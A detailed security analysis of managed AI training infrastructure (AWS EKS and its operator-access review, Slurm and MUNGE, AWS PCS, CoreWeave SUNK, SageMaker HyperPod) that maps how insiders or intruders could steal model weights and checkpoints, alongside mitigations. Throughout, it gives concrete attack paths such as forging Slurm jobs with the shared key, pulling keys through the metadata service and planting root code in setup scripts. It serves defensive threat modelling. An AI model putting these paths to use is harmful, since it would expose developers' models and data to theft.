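The review took six weeks, including planning. NCC Group interviewed senior members of the EKS team, watched demonstrations by screen sharing, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. It also asked for evidence on particular points, and AWS showed, for example, that operators' access depends on time-limited membership of an on-call group and that only selected staff can open the storage that holds its security logs.

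This was a design review, which assesses whether a system would be secure if it were built as described. Natesan and Leadbeater did not try to break the system itself, for example by sending the administrative APIs a forbidden command, and they write that they cannot attest to "whether the implementation matches the design". Their findings also apply only to EKS as AWS presented it in 2025.

A flaw in another part of AWS illustrates the difference. In 2025, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could take over several of AWS's public code repositories, including one for a software library used by the AWS web console. Wiz's *CodeBreach* traces the problem to a misconfiguration in CodeBuild, AWS's build service. The filter meant to stop untrusted contributors from starting privileged builds was missing two characters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CodeBuild Flaw Put AWS Console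 Supply Chain At Risk*. TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability could have let hackers take over* reports that AWS fixed it within 48 hours and that nobody detected any abuse. A filter that admits only trusted contributors is a sensible design, so a design review could easily have missed the error.

The EKS allowlist is also a filter, and NCC Group did not review its code or the specific commands it allows. For example, if an approved command displays a log file whose name the operator supplies, and the filter accepted a name that pointed to another directory, the operator might be able to read files that AWS never meant to expose. There is no evidence of such a flaw, but the review could not have ruled one out.

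AWS's compliance audits fill part of this gap. For its SOC 2 Type II report, which customers can download, outside auditors check whether controls worked over a period of time. Such audits usually rely on records and samples, though, and do not replace a skilled attempt to break in.

### What counts as customer content

All the claims about reading data depend on AWS's definition of customer content. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* defines it as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS, plus any results computed from them. Container images qualify, and so do model weights, whether the developer uploads them or produces them by training on AWS.

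The definition excludes resource identifiers, tags, access controls, rules, usage policies and permissions. EKS operators have controlled access to such information, and the EKS team told NCC Group that operators need it for troubleshooting. On a training cluster, it could include the names of nodes, namespaces and service accounts. An operator might learn from these names that a large run is under way, roughly how many machines it uses, and which identity can read its checkpoints. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of these fields, so a developer should avoid naming a namespace after an unreleased model.

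It would be more serious if operators could change this information as well as read it. A Kubernetes role binding, which grants a set of permissions to an account, is an access control and therefore not customer content, but a new binding could let another account read the cluster's secrets. The review did not cover access to information outside the definition of customer content, so a customer cannot tell from it whether any approved command can edit a binding. The customer's audit log should show such an edit if it goes through the API server, and AWS publishes sample searches for finding one.

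### A curious or coerced employee

Suppose an EKS engineer wants to steal a customer's model weights, or is being threatened into stealing them. If the system works as designed, the engineer can run only approved commands, none of which can read a secret or reach the training nodes. To add a more useful command, the engineer would need a colleague's approval. The engineer could steal a backup of etcd but not decrypt it.

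The engineer might then try the nodes, which hold the weights in memory. These run on AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, which NCC Group had reviewed earlier. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven claims that NCC Group found the design to support. They include the claims that no employee can log in to the physical host, read encrypted disks or read encrypted network traffic. The EKS control plane also runs only on Nitro machines, which protects the API server's memory in the same way.

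Neither review covers checkpoints in S3, and AWS does not name S3 among its examples of services with zero operator access. For S3, AWS relies on encryption and Forward Access Sessions. Under the latter, when one AWS service acts on a customer's data in another, it must present cryptographic proof that the customer authorized the operation. By design, AWS has no master key that would let its services act without this proof.

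An engineer who tried any of this would also risk getting caught. AWS traces each administrative action to a named person and allows no shared accounts. Programs on its machines quickly copy their logs to a system the security team runs, and an alert goes out if one of those programs stops. Separate teams control access and monitor it, so an engineer who persuaded the first team to grant extra access would still have to avoid being noticed by the second.

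AWS says in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* that its design prevents "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". This is a good argument for technical limits over background checks and supervision, because the limits don't depend on an employee's honesty or courage. A blackmailer who controls an on-call engineer, or an outsider who steals the engineer's login, gains only the ability to run approved commands, though NCC Group did not set out to study outsiders. The protection also covers every EKS control plane, whether the customer manages its own nodes or leaves them to AWS.

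### Collusion and orders from above

Natesan and Leadbeater describe the control plane as a boundary that operators cannot cross "unilaterally". Requiring a second approver stops a thief who controls only one account, but not two people who conspire or one person who has also taken over a colleague's account. AWS has not said how many approvals a change needs or who can give them.

The controls are even weaker against an attack ordered by senior management. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. In his scenario, an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft tells a corporate espionage team to steal a competitor's model. The team could edit access logs or redirect a new virtual machine to hardware it controls, then extract the weights from memory. Habryka estimated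 a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worthwhile within a year.

An Anthropic employee replied that executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, and doubted that the companies have teams for stealing from their partners. Amazon would certainly risk a great deal, since its cloud business depends on customers' trust. But the reply concerns motive, and the EKS review does not settle whether the theft would be technically possible. NCC Group did not examine physical attacks on training nodes, and requiring a second approver does little to prevent theft if both approvers have the same instructions.

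A government could also pressure AWS to hand over customer data. AWS says it will disclose customer content if the law or a binding order requires it, but that it first tries to refer the government to the customer, and notifies the customer unless the law forbids this. If EKS works as designed, AWS could not comply by asking an operator to fetch the data. It would have to build a new tool or use another service that holds the same data, such as the one that stores the checkpoints. Whether a court could make AWS build such a tool would depend on the country.

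### An intruder in the deployment pipeline

The restrictions on employees make the pipeline a more attractive target. Every control plane machine accepts software from it, so an intruder who controlled it could install an altered API server without needing a shell or a new administrative command. The intruder would then have all the API server's powers over a training cluster. If the altered version went out as a routine update, it could reach many customers' clusters before anyone noticed.

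Multi-party approval helps if the malicious change is in the source code that reviewers read, but it helps less if the intruder controls the machine that builds the program from approved source code, or hides the change in an outside library that reviewers have no reason to inspect. Companies can defend against these attacks, for instance by building the same program on separate machines and comparing the results. NCC Group looked at approval and access management for changes to the administrative APIs, but a detailed review of the pipeline was out of scope. The review therefore provides decent evidence that a lone employee cannot push unapproved code through the normal process, but very little evidence about whether a skilled intruder could subvert the process itself.

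### An intruder with a machine's credentials

Software does most of the work in a managed service, and it needs its own accounts. Natesan and Leadbeater excluded these machine service accounts from the review, along with the question of who can obtain their credentials. They also excluded every kind of attacker other than AWS personnel.

One account this leaves out is eks:addon-manager, which EKS uses to install and update add-ons such as storage drivers and monitoring agents. AWS's *Amazon EKS add-ons* says that EKS gives this account the cluster-admin role, which permits every action on every type of object in the cluster. Anyone who stole its credentials could reach the weights in memory through a privileged pod, or use the training job's identity to read the checkpoints. Forward Access Sessions would probably not stop someone from reading the checkpoints this way, because the customer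 has already authorized the training job to read them.

The thief would still have less power than someone who controlled the API server. The API server would apply the customer's admission checks until the thief deleted them, and it would record each step in the audit log, including the request for a token. A developer could set an alarm for any request by eks:addon-manager unrelated to add-ons.

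Customers can also remove the cluster-admin role from the account. The cluster keeps running, but the customer has to manage its add-ons because EKS no longer can. The account also has a narrower role, which lets it read secrets throughout the cluster but not create pods, according to the permissions in AWS's *How do I resolve permission issues for Amazon EKS add-on manager*. A developer worried about this account would therefore have to restrict the narrower role too, or keep valuable passwords and keys out of Kubernetes secrets.

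## Managed Slurm: AWS Parallel Computing Service and CoreWeave SUNK

Slurm comes from supercomputing centres, where one organisation typically owns all the machines and knows all the users. Its security depends on every machine in the cluster correctly reporting which user is making a request. Trusting those reports is reasonable inside one machine room, but a managed service splits the cluster between two companies.

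AWS Parallel Computing Service (PCS) runs Slurm's central program in one of Amazon's own accounts and the compute nodes in the customer's account. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, runs Slurm inside Kubernetes and calls the combination SUNK, for "Slurm on Kubernetes". SageMaker HyperPod and Azure CycleCloud also offer Slurm clusters.

### How Slurm starts a job

A researcher usually uses SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, to connect to a login node, a shared machine for preparing and submitting jobs. The submit command sends the job to the controller, a program called slurmctld that keeps the queue, monitors the nodes and decides where each job runs. Once enough nodes are free, the controller contacts slurmd, an agent on every compute node, which starts the job's processes. Another program, slurmdbd, records who ran what in an accounting database.

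Linux identifies each user by a number, the UID, and uses it to decide which files a process may open. slurmd starts each process under the UID in the controller's request, so every machine has to use the same UID for the same person. Only root, the Linux administrator account, can start processes as other users, so slurmd "must execute as the root user", according to the *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that developed Slurm.

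SchedMD recommends running the controller under an ordinary account. This limits what an intruder can do to the controller's own machine but doesn't protect the nodes, because the controller can make slurmd on any node start a program as any user. Many clusters also have a prolog, a script that slurmd runs before each job, normally as root. If the nodes download their configuration from the controller, an intruder on the controller could substitute a malicious prolog and gain root on every node that starts a job.

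The controller also stores the script and environment variables of each batch job. Researchers often put access tokens for outside services in those variables, so an intruder on the controller could collect the tokens without accessing a compute node.

An intruder could stop a training run even more easily, by deleting the controller's saved state files and forcing it to restart. The controller saves the cluster's state to these files every five seconds by default, and if it restarts without them, Slurm cancels all queued and running jobs.

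### One key for the whole cluster

By default, Slurm uses MUNGE, a separate authentication service, to check that a request comes from the user it names. MUNGE's daemon on the sending machine gets the requesting user's UID from the operating system and seals it into a credential with a secret key. The receiving machine checks the credential with its own copy of the key. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* lists the machines that need a copy: the controller, the accounting server, every compute node and every machine from which users submit jobs.

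Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had its own authentication plugin, auth/slurm, which likewise relies on a shared key. When it uses a file of several keys, each must be for HS256, an algorithm that computes a tag t from a key k and a message m:

t = HMAC-SHA256(k, m)

The receiver recomputes t and compares the result with the t it received. This requires k, so any machine that can check a message can also forge one. EKS avoids this problem for its service account tokens by signing them with a private key and publishing only the matching public key.

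A thousand-node Slurm cluster therefore has more than a thousand copies of a key that lets its holder impersonate any user. SchedMD warns that users with root on a machine that submits jobs can read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. An attacker could also impersonate the owner of the main training run. Slurm lets users start additional programs inside their running jobs, so the attacker could start one on the training nodes that have the weights in memory.

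The attacker may not need the controller. Slurm can use the same key to authenticate the controller's orders to launch jobs, so someone with the key and network access to a node could probably forge an order and send it directly to slurmd. The job would then not appear in the queue or the accounting database.

Kubernetes permissions are much finer than Slurm's. An RBAC rule can let one service account read one type of object in one namespace, while Slurm has a few administrative ranks and otherwise relies on Linux user accounts to control access. Each kubelet also normally has its own credential, so an intruder on one Kubernetes node gets only the secrets mounted there. Both systems enforce their permissions centrally, so compromising the Kubernetes API server or the Slurm controller defeats them. In Slurm, leaking the shared key from any single node can do as much damage as compromising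 the controller.

### Why root on a node can often read checkpoints

Many Slurm clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system such as Lustre or NFS. In the usual configuration, when a process tries to read a file, the node sends the process's UID to the file server. The server checks the UID against the file's permissions but cannot independently verify that the UID is correct.

Suppose UID 2001 owns the checkpoint directory. An attacker with root on any node that can mount the file system can start a process as UID 2001 and read the files. An attacker who has only the Slurm key can read them without root by submitting a job as UID 2001. In the file server's logs, both would look like ordinary reads by the owner from a legitimate node.

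Administrators often turn on root squash, which makes the server treat requests from UID 0 (root) as if they came from a user with no rights. This prevents accidents, but an attacker with root can switch to the file owner's UID first. Kerberos, a system of signed login tickets, is a stronger defence because the server requires proof of identity from each user, but an attacker with root on a node can steal the tickets of users working there. Lustre can also confine a group of nodes to one subdirectory, so a node used for small experiments cannot reach the main model's checkpoints.

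Encryption doesn't solve the problem. According to AWS, its managed Lustre service encrypts data on disk and in transit, and the service's persistent file systems accept a customer-managed key. But the key's policy does not distinguish between UIDs.

Some clusters don't separate users at all. ParallelCluster is an AWS tool for Slurm clusters that customers run themselves. AWS Labs warns in a guide to the tool that every job runs as root if users don't have their own Linux identities. On such a cluster, a contractor with permission to run a small test can probably read everything, and the accounting database can't show who did it.

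### Flaws in MUNGE and Slurm

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw that could let an ordinary user steal the key that verifies credentials and use it to impersonate any user. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) describes how a message with an oversized address-length field could overflow a buffer in the daemon and corrupt its internal state, allowing the attacker to extract the key. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. Titouan Lazard of the security firm LEXFO reported it, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that used it.

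The attack works only from a machine that runs the MUNGE daemon, but every Slurm user on a cluster that uses MUNGE has access to one. Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told administrators to treat the flaw like one that gives local users root access (Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*).

The two maintainers gave different advice about the key. Dunlap recommended scheduling maintenance to replace it after installing the fix. Wickberg advised against replacing it at sites that patched promptly, because it can't be done safely while the cluster is running. Administrators on the Slurm mailing list reported installing the patch without disturbing jobs. The patch stops the leak, but a key stolen earlier still works. Wickberg's advice is probably sensible for most universities. A company whose checkpoints are worth stealing has more reason to follow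 Dunlap's advice and replace the key at the next planned stop, even if that interrupts a training run.

Clusters that used auth/slurm were unaffected. From version 24.05 on, their administrators can also replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once, by listing the old and new keys in one file. But a MUNGE cluster cannot safely switch to auth/slurm while jobs are running.

Two recent flaws in Slurm itself let lower-ranked managers exceed their permissions. Wickberg (2025) announced a fix for CVE-2025-43904, a permission error that let a Coordinator, who manages one group's accounts, promote a user to Administrator. In September 2026, Slurm's developers fixed a similar error that let an Operator, a rank below Administrator, alter Administrators' accounts. An Administrator can cancel or reprioritise anyone's jobs, and so can stall a training run.

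The September release fixed several other problems, which Wickberg, in a notice on CVE-2026-65107 and related flaws, lists with their causes:

- Slurm skipped a credential check when its sbcast command, which copies files to a job's nodes, copied shared libraries.
- The program that cleans up after a container could delete files outside the container's directory.
- The accounting service accepted cluster names with characters that are unsafe in a database query, an error that can let an attacker insert commands of their own.
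- Malformed messages could crash slurmd or make it read beyond the end of a buffer.

The crashes mainly threaten availability. The sbcast flaw matters more for secrecy, because Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes it as giving users access they would not normally have.

Slurm's paying customers heard about these flaws on August 19, before the public release, and could request patches. In 2025 they had two weeks' notice. Users of free Linux packages may have to wait much longer for fixes. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) fixed flaws from 2023 in the Slurm package for Ubuntu 22.04, including one that could let attackers bypass integrity checks on messages. A managed service can shorten this delay if the provider patches quickly. For many customers, that benefit may outweigh the added risk of an intruder at the provider.

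### AWS Parallel Computing Service

When a customer creates a PCS cluster, AWS starts the controller in a service-owned account and connects it to the nodes through a network interface in the customer's VPC (AWS). This resembles EKS, with a Slurm controller in place of the Kubernetes API server. According to AWS, customers change Slurm's settings through an AWS API that checks each value before accepting it.

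In March 2026, AWS (2026) added settings for the accounting service and for cgroups, a Linux feature that limits which processors, memory and devices a job can use. Cgroups can stop a job from opening a GPU that Slurm has assigned to someone else on the same node. The accounting settings control how long records are kept and include privacy options that can make it harder for ordinary users to learn about other people's jobs. A long retention period would help a customer investigate a theft months later.

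**The shared key** is available to both AWS and the customer. According to AWS, PCS generates the key, stores it in the customer's AWS Secrets Manager and configures the nodes with it. The customer can retrieve it to set up a login node by hand. The instructions tell the customer to save it under the file name that auth/slurm uses, which suggests that PCS clusters set up this way don't depend on MUNGE.

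Since October 2025, customers have been able to replace the key without creating a new cluster (AWS, 2025). Replacing the key shuts out a thief who copied the old one, but would not shut out an intruder inside PCS, because the controller needs the new key too.

A new node gets the key when it registers. PCS launches the machine in the customer's account with an IAM role attached, and the machine uses that role to call PCS and name the cluster to join. The reply contains the controller's addresses, an ID for the node and the shared key, according to AWS's *RegisterComputeNodeGroupInstance*. That page calls the key a "Munge key", perhaps a leftover from an earlier design.

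This arrangement could let a low-privileged user obtain the key. The role's credentials come from the instance metadata service, a local web address that ordinary programs on the machine can reach unless an administrator restricts it. A researcher's job might therefore be able to fetch the credentials, repeat the registration call and receive the key. PCS rejects some calls, such as those where the account doesn't match the cluster, but these checks may not distinguish a researcher's program from the node's own software.

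AWS's *Step 4* warns of a closely related attack on login nodes, where a user who can reach the metadata service might fetch the key and impersonate other users. It suggests restricting the service to root and administrators, or delivering the key another way. The same precautions should apply to compute nodes in a cluster that holds valuable weights. If jobs get their S3 credentials from the metadata service, restricting it means the developer has to supply those credentials separately.

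The node's role can also expose checkpoints directly. One of the policies that AWS suggests adding to it grants read access to all S3 buckets. If a developer adds this policy and the buckets' own policies don't block it, any job that can obtain the role's credentials can read every model's checkpoints in the account. EKS can give each pod a separate workload identity, but everyone who uses a PCS node shares one role, so S3's logs would show the role but not which researcher used it.

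AWS's usual identity system does not authenticate researchers who connect over SSH (AWS). The customer must maintain the researchers' Linux accounts separately, and removing someone's AWS access would not necessarily stop them from submitting jobs.

An intruder who controlled the PCS controller could start programs as any user on any node, and through them use the node's role and read the file systems. As with EKS, the nodes need a network path to Amazon's side, and stolen weights could leave along it. NCC Group's findings about staff access cover only EKS, so they don't show how hard this would be for an Amazon employee. PCS can send Slurm's logs to the customer, but an intruder in the controller could leave entries out. The customer would do better to record which processes start on each node and send those records to storage that the nodes cannot alter.

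### SUNK: Slurm inside a managed Kubernetes cluster

CoreWeave sells capacity to some of the largest AI developers. OpenAI committed $22.4 billion to it in three deals for training, according to *CoreWeave*, a review of the company's clusters by Nanos, Nishball and Patel at the research firm SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave was already running large training jobs under SUNK in 2023, when a benchmark run used 3,584 H100 GPUs (SchedMD's *Slurm and or vs Kubernetes*).

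In SUNK, each Slurm compute node is a Kubernetes pod that runs slurmd, and CoreWeave's software places one such pod on each physical machine. The login nodes, controller and accounting database are also pods. All these pods run in the customer's cluster on CoreWeave Kubernetes Service (CKS). CoreWeave operates that cluster's API server, etcd database and scheduler, and maintains the operating system and drivers on the nodes (CoreWeave).

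CoreWeave offers SUNK in two modes. In SUNK Standard, the customer installs, configures and upgrades Slurm. In SUNK Self-Service, which CoreWeave recommends for new clusters on CKS, the customer describes the cluster in a single Kubernetes object, and CoreWeave creates and maintains everything it describes. The program that does this runs outside the customer's cluster, in a control plane that CoreWeave manages, according to CoreWeave's *SUNK Self-Service*. The program can create nodes, login pods and storage volumes in the customer's cluster. If one such control plane serves many customers, an intruder there could reach all their clusters.

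| | AWS PCS | SUNK Standard | SUNK Self-Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Slurm controller runs | Amazon's account | Customer's CKS cluster | Customer's CKS cluster |
| Who maintains it | AWS | Customer | CoreWeave |
| Who operates the Kubernetes control plane beneath it | Not applicable | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
| Who chooses the Slurm node software | Customer, through the machine image | Customer, who can build custom images | CoreWeave |
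| Main boundary between customers | Amazon's Nitro System | Separate machines and a network processor | Separate machines and a network processor |

The choice of mode affects maintenance more than the consequences of a breach. Anyone who controls the CKS API server can run commands inside the Slurm controller's pod, whichever company maintains Slurm. In slides from 2023, CoreWeave described storing Slurm's configuration in Kubernetes configuration objects and secrets, and mounting it across all the components. If SUNK still stores the authentication key this way, anyone who controls the API server can also read the key.

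### Two schedulers on one node

Both Slurm and Kubernetes can start code on a SUNK node, and neither has a full record of what is running. According to CoreWeave, Slurm doesn't account for pods that the default Kubernetes scheduler places. An attacker could use Kubernetes to start a pod beside the training job, and the Slurm queue and accounting database would show nothing unusual.

Kubernetes controls can also miss Slurm jobs. These jobs run within the existing slurmd pod, so Kubernetes does not need to create a new pod for each one. An admission webhook that checks pods would therefore not run for an individual Slurm job, and an audit log of API server requests would not record it. Jobs in the same pod may also share any Kubernetes credentials the pod has.

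CoreWeave's SUNK Pod Scheduler places Kubernetes pods according to Slurm's priorities, so that pods and Slurm jobs can share nodes. It helps allocate resources but isn't a security barrier, because pods use it only if their specification names it. A developer could write an admission rule that rejects any non-system pod that doesn't name it. This would stop a careless or low-privileged user from bypassing the scheduler, but not somebody who controls the API server. To find unauthorised work, the developer would have to compare both schedulers' records with the processes running on each node.

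SUNK also copies the status of nodes between Slurm and Kubernetes. If a pod isn't ready, Slurm marks that node as drained and stops giving it jobs. An attacker who controls only the Kubernetes side could use this to take nodes away from Slurm, and the interruption might look like a hardware fault.

An attacker could also reach the training job through the container image it runs. CoreWeave operates a proxy in each region that caches images and the lists of their contents, so a node that requests the tag "latest" may get an old version. CoreWeave therefore recommends that customers request an image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. This also helps security, because an intruder in the proxy could return a different image for a tag, but the node should reject an image that doesn't match the requested digest.

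SUNK can also create Linux accounts and their SSH login keys from CoreWeave's identity service. Under Self-Service, each user's public key is part of their CoreWeave profile. An attacker who could edit a researcher's profile might add their own key, log in as that researcher and read the files the researcher can read, without exploiting Slurm or Kubernetes.

SUNK customers also depend on CoreWeave for some security fixes. Nanos and colleagues report that the company maintains its own modified version of Slurm, so its engineers may have to adapt each patch before customers can install it.

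### What replaces the hypervisor

CKS runs the customer's containers on an operating system with direct access to the hardware, without the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart on AWS. A researcher who escapes from a container may therefore gain control of the physical machine.

CoreWeave limits the effect of a compromise on other customers by giving each machine to only one customer at a time. According to Nanos and colleagues, the machine boots over the network into a clean state before another customer can use it. The baseboard management controller, a small computer inside a server that can restart the server even when the operating system is down, is a common hiding place for persistent malware. CoreWeave has disabled the host operating system's connections to this controller and isolated the controller's network.

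The main barrier between customers is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. CoreWeave puts an NVIDIA BlueField DPU on every node and runs software on it called Nimbus, which handles firewall rules and encryption and determines which private networks the node belongs to (CoreWeave). Because the DPU runs separately from the host, an intruder with root on the host should not be able to turn off these rules.

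A second part of Nimbus runs in CoreWeave's management cluster and controls the DPUs. An intruder who took it over could loosen a customer's firewall or move a node to another network. CoreWeave says the DPU also handles network booting, so the intruder might be able to supply an altered operating system at the next restart. CoreWeave uses signed firmware and measured boot, which records what a machine loads as it starts. These checks should reveal an outsider's changes, but they help less if the intruder also controls the system that evaluates the results.

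Egress limits may be weaker on CKS than on EKS, because CKS customers define private networks as Kubernetes objects, which Nimbus then applies to the DPUs. An attacker who controlled the API server might be able to change those definitions and open a path for stolen weights. A developer should find out which of its outbound limits depend on that API server before relying on them.

The DPU does little to separate people within one company. Nanos and colleagues note that even a customer who rents an entire data centre needs to isolate interns, consultants and outside collaborators from one another. SUNK separates these users mainly through Linux accounts, Slurm's limits and the permissions on shared storage.

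CoreWeave's storage cache may add to the problem. It keeps copies of data from object storage on the local disks of every GPU node, and in public benchmarks it delivered over 7 GB per second per GPU. At that speed, a node with eight GPUs could read a 2 TB model in about 36 seconds. If checkpoints pass through the cache, someone with root on an experimental node might also find pieces of another team's model on that node's disks.

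AWS rules out staff access to customer data for EKS control planes, whereas CoreWeave says only that it limits such access to critical operations. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave staff reach production systems through Teleport, an access gateway that supports customer approvals and records sessions, including keystrokes. If customer approval is required, the customer can refuse an unexpected request, but an intruder who bypassed the gateway would not need that approval.

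## SageMaker HyperPod: node replacement, roles and encryption keys

SageMaker HyperPod supplies and maintains the machines in a training cluster, while Slurm or EKS schedules the jobs. When a GPU fails, HyperPod can replace the node and restart the job without waiting for an engineer. This requires standing permission to start machines that can read the model's checkpoints, and an intruder in HyperPod would have the same permission.

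### How HyperPod replaces a failed node

HyperPod runs a monitoring agent on every node with GPUs or Trainium chips. The agent looks for faults such as an unresponsive GPU or errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod announces health monitoring agent support for Slurm clusters* (2025). On EKS clusters, the customer installs the agent, and automatic recovery doesn't work without it.

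A typical recovery has five steps:

1. The agent detects a fault and marks the node as unhealthy.
2. HyperPod reboots the node or replaces it with a new one.
3. A new node starts from a machine image and takes on the IAM role of its instance group, a set of nodes with the same settings. On many clusters it also downloads a setup script from S3 and runs it.
4. If the customer has turned on deep health checks, HyperPod stress-tests the node's GPUs and network before it accepts work.
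5. The job restarts from its last checkpoint.

An attacker who controlled the agent could report healthy nodes as faulty and have HyperPod replace them repeatedly. The developer would probably blame bad hardware at first. False reports would also let the attacker choose when new nodes start, which would be useful if they had tampered with the setup script.

Two optional features put more of Amazon's software close to the weights. Hao Zheng and two AWS colleagues describe both in *Run agent-driven Amazon SageMaker HyperPod operations with InstantStart*, a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub. One is a training operator that can restart a single failed process instead of the whole job. It starts the training processes through an Amazon program called hyperpodrun, which runs in the same container as the weights. The other, managed tiered checkpointing, keeps some checkpoint data in the nodes'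 ordinary memory. An intruder who could alter the software for either feature might be able to read the weights without changing the developer's code.

### Whose account the machines are in

HyperPod nodes run in an AWS account that belongs to Amazon, whereas nodes on ordinary EKS run in the customer's account. The documentation mentions this mostly in passing. AWS's *Prerequisites for using SageMaker HyperPod* refers to a "SageMaker HyperPod service account" in its advice on where to put file systems. The permissions customers must grant are also consistent with this. One of them, CreateNetworkInterfacePermission, lets another AWS account attach a network interface from the customer's VPC to its own machine.

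Each node joins the customer's VPC through such an interface, so the customer's routes and firewall rules apply to traffic through that interface. EKS mode requires a customer VPC. In Slurm mode the VPC is optional, and a cluster without one uses the SageMaker platform's network. A developer who accepts this default has no firewall of its own between the nodes and the outside world, and can't move the cluster to its own VPC later because AWS doesn't let customers change a cluster's VPC settings after creating it.

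The account that owns a virtual machine can normally stop it, replace it or copy its disks. On HyperPod, Amazon's service can do these things, and the customer's own logs might not show when it does. NCC Group's EKS review doesn't show which Amazon employees could use these powers. The limits on access to Nitro hosts should still protect the memory of nodes that run on Nitro.

The scheduler's controller runs in a different place in each mode. In EKS mode, HyperPod supplies only the worker nodes, and each HyperPod cluster attaches to one EKS cluster, according to AWS's *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Amazon EKS*. EKS runs the API server. The developer therefore depends on both managed services, since an intruder could reach the weights by starting a pod through EKS or by supplying an altered node through HyperPod.

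In Slurm mode, the controller runs on one of the cluster's own nodes, and the customer can log in to it as an administrator. AWS doesn't give PCS customers this access. Administrator access lets a developer inspect and patch Slurm, but any employee who gets an administrator's shell on the controller can also copy the key that Slurm's machines share.

### The service's role and the nodes' roles

HyperPod creates a service-linked role in the customer's account, and only HyperPod can assume it. AWS's *AmazonSageMakerHyperPodServiceRolePolicy* allows the role to read information about the account's EKS clusters, create log groups for HyperPod and write entries to them. Someone who gained control of the role could learn the clusters' addresses and settings and add false log entries, but could not use these permissions to read a checkpoint. The customer can't tighten the policy, because AWS maintains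 it.

However, AWS also says that HyperPod uses this role to help replace nodes and restart jobs, and the listed permissions are too weak for that. AWS's *Review access policy permissions* explains that EKS can grant rights inside Kubernetes through separate access policies, which contain no IAM permissions. A developer who wants to know what HyperPod can do should therefore also check the cluster's access entries, which show who has been given such rights.

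The nodes use another role, which the customer creates and assigns to an instance group. AWS provides a basic policy for it that lets nodes send metrics and logs, connect to Systems Manager (AWS's remote administration service), and read S3 buckets in the customer's account whose names start with "sagemaker-". The S3 permission is meant for fetching setup scripts, but it may also expose trained models, because SageMaker's Python library creates a default bucket with the same prefix and many teams store models there. Unless another policy blocks access, anyone who obtains a node's credentials could read those models. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping checkpoints in buckets with other names and using bucket policies to restrict who can read them.

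In EKS mode, the role needs more permissions. AWS's sample policy allows nodes to create, attach, detach and delete network interfaces and to download container images, without limiting these rights to particular resources. An intruder with the role's credentials could disconnect other machines in the account or copy training images, which often contain source code. The policy can also let nodes obtain credentials through EKS Pod Identity, but an intruder would also need a pod's token. AWS suggests different roles for different instance groups, so the nodes for small experiments don't need the same rights as those that train the main model.

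By default on EKS, only pods that share the node's network can reach the metadata service that supplies the role's credentials, according to AWS's *Getting started with Amazon EKS support in SageMaker HyperPod*. An admission rule that stops researchers from creating such pods would block this access. Slurm jobs usually run directly on the node, so the administrator should block their access to the metadata service, as on PCS.

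### Setup scripts

HyperPod's setup scripts, called lifecycle scripts, run as root to install software and create user accounts. Anyone who can change the copy in S3 can therefore run code as root on every node that starts afterwards.

Automatic replacement makes this attack much easier because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to rebuild the cluster. The next hardware failure will bring in a new node that runs the altered script. The script could leave behind a program that waits for the job to restart and then copies the part of the model on that node. It could also send the training job's credentials to the attacker, who could use them to read the whole checkpoint.

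The nodes need only read access to the scripts. A tight policy lets only a few administrators change them and sends an alert whenever someone does. AWS also recommends restricting the bucket to requests from the customer's VPC.

Slurm clusters no longer need the scripts, because since May 2026 HyperPod has offered a machine image that already contains the required software and configuration, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI-based node lifecycle configuration for Slurm clusters* (2026). This removes the S3 bucket as a target, but an intruder who could alter Amazon's image could still run code on every new node. For most customers this is probably an improvement, since Amazon is likely to guard its images better than a small team guards its scripts.

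### Access for researchers and administrators

HyperPod users can open a shell on a node through Systems Manager, which checks their IAM permissions and relays the connection through AWS. In both Slurm and EKS mode, AWS's sample policy for scientists lets them start sessions on "all resources", which includes every node of every HyperPod cluster in the account and any other machine there that accepts Systems Manager sessions.

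Systems Manager normally starts a session under an account with administrator rights. In Slurm mode, a scientist with the sample policy could open a session on the controller, copy the shared key and submit jobs as the owner of the main training run. In EKS mode, the scientist could log in to a training node and read its memory, bypassing Kubernetes permission rules. A contractor hired to run small experiments might therefore be able to steal the company's main model without exploiting a bug.

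A tighter policy would name only the cluster that the scientist works on. The scientist could still open a session on every node in that cluster, so the administrator should also turn on the Run As feature in Systems Manager. It opens the session under a Linux account matched to the user's IAM identity. If that account has no administrator rights, ordinary file permissions apply again. Researchers on EKS may not need shell access, since they can submit jobs and read logs through Kubernetes.

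AWS's *Setting up Kubernetes role-based access control* includes a sample role that lets scientists create pods, run commands inside pods and read secrets throughout a namespace called kubeflow. If the main training run is in that namespace, every scientist with this role could run commands in its containers. Giving each team its own namespace would limit scientists to their own team's jobs.

Administrators can have far broader access. AWS's sample policy for creating clusters allows its holder to read every S3 bucket in the account, change bucket policies, create IAM roles and attach new permissions to them. Unless other policies block it, a stolen administrator login with these permissions would expose all the checkpoints in the account. AWS also provides a much shorter policy for routine work, which has no S3 permissions. The EKS version of this shorter policy still lets its holder grant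 people access to any EKS cluster in the account, so it can also be used to reach the weights. A careful developer would use the broad policy to set up a cluster, then remove the policy and require a second person's approval to restore it.

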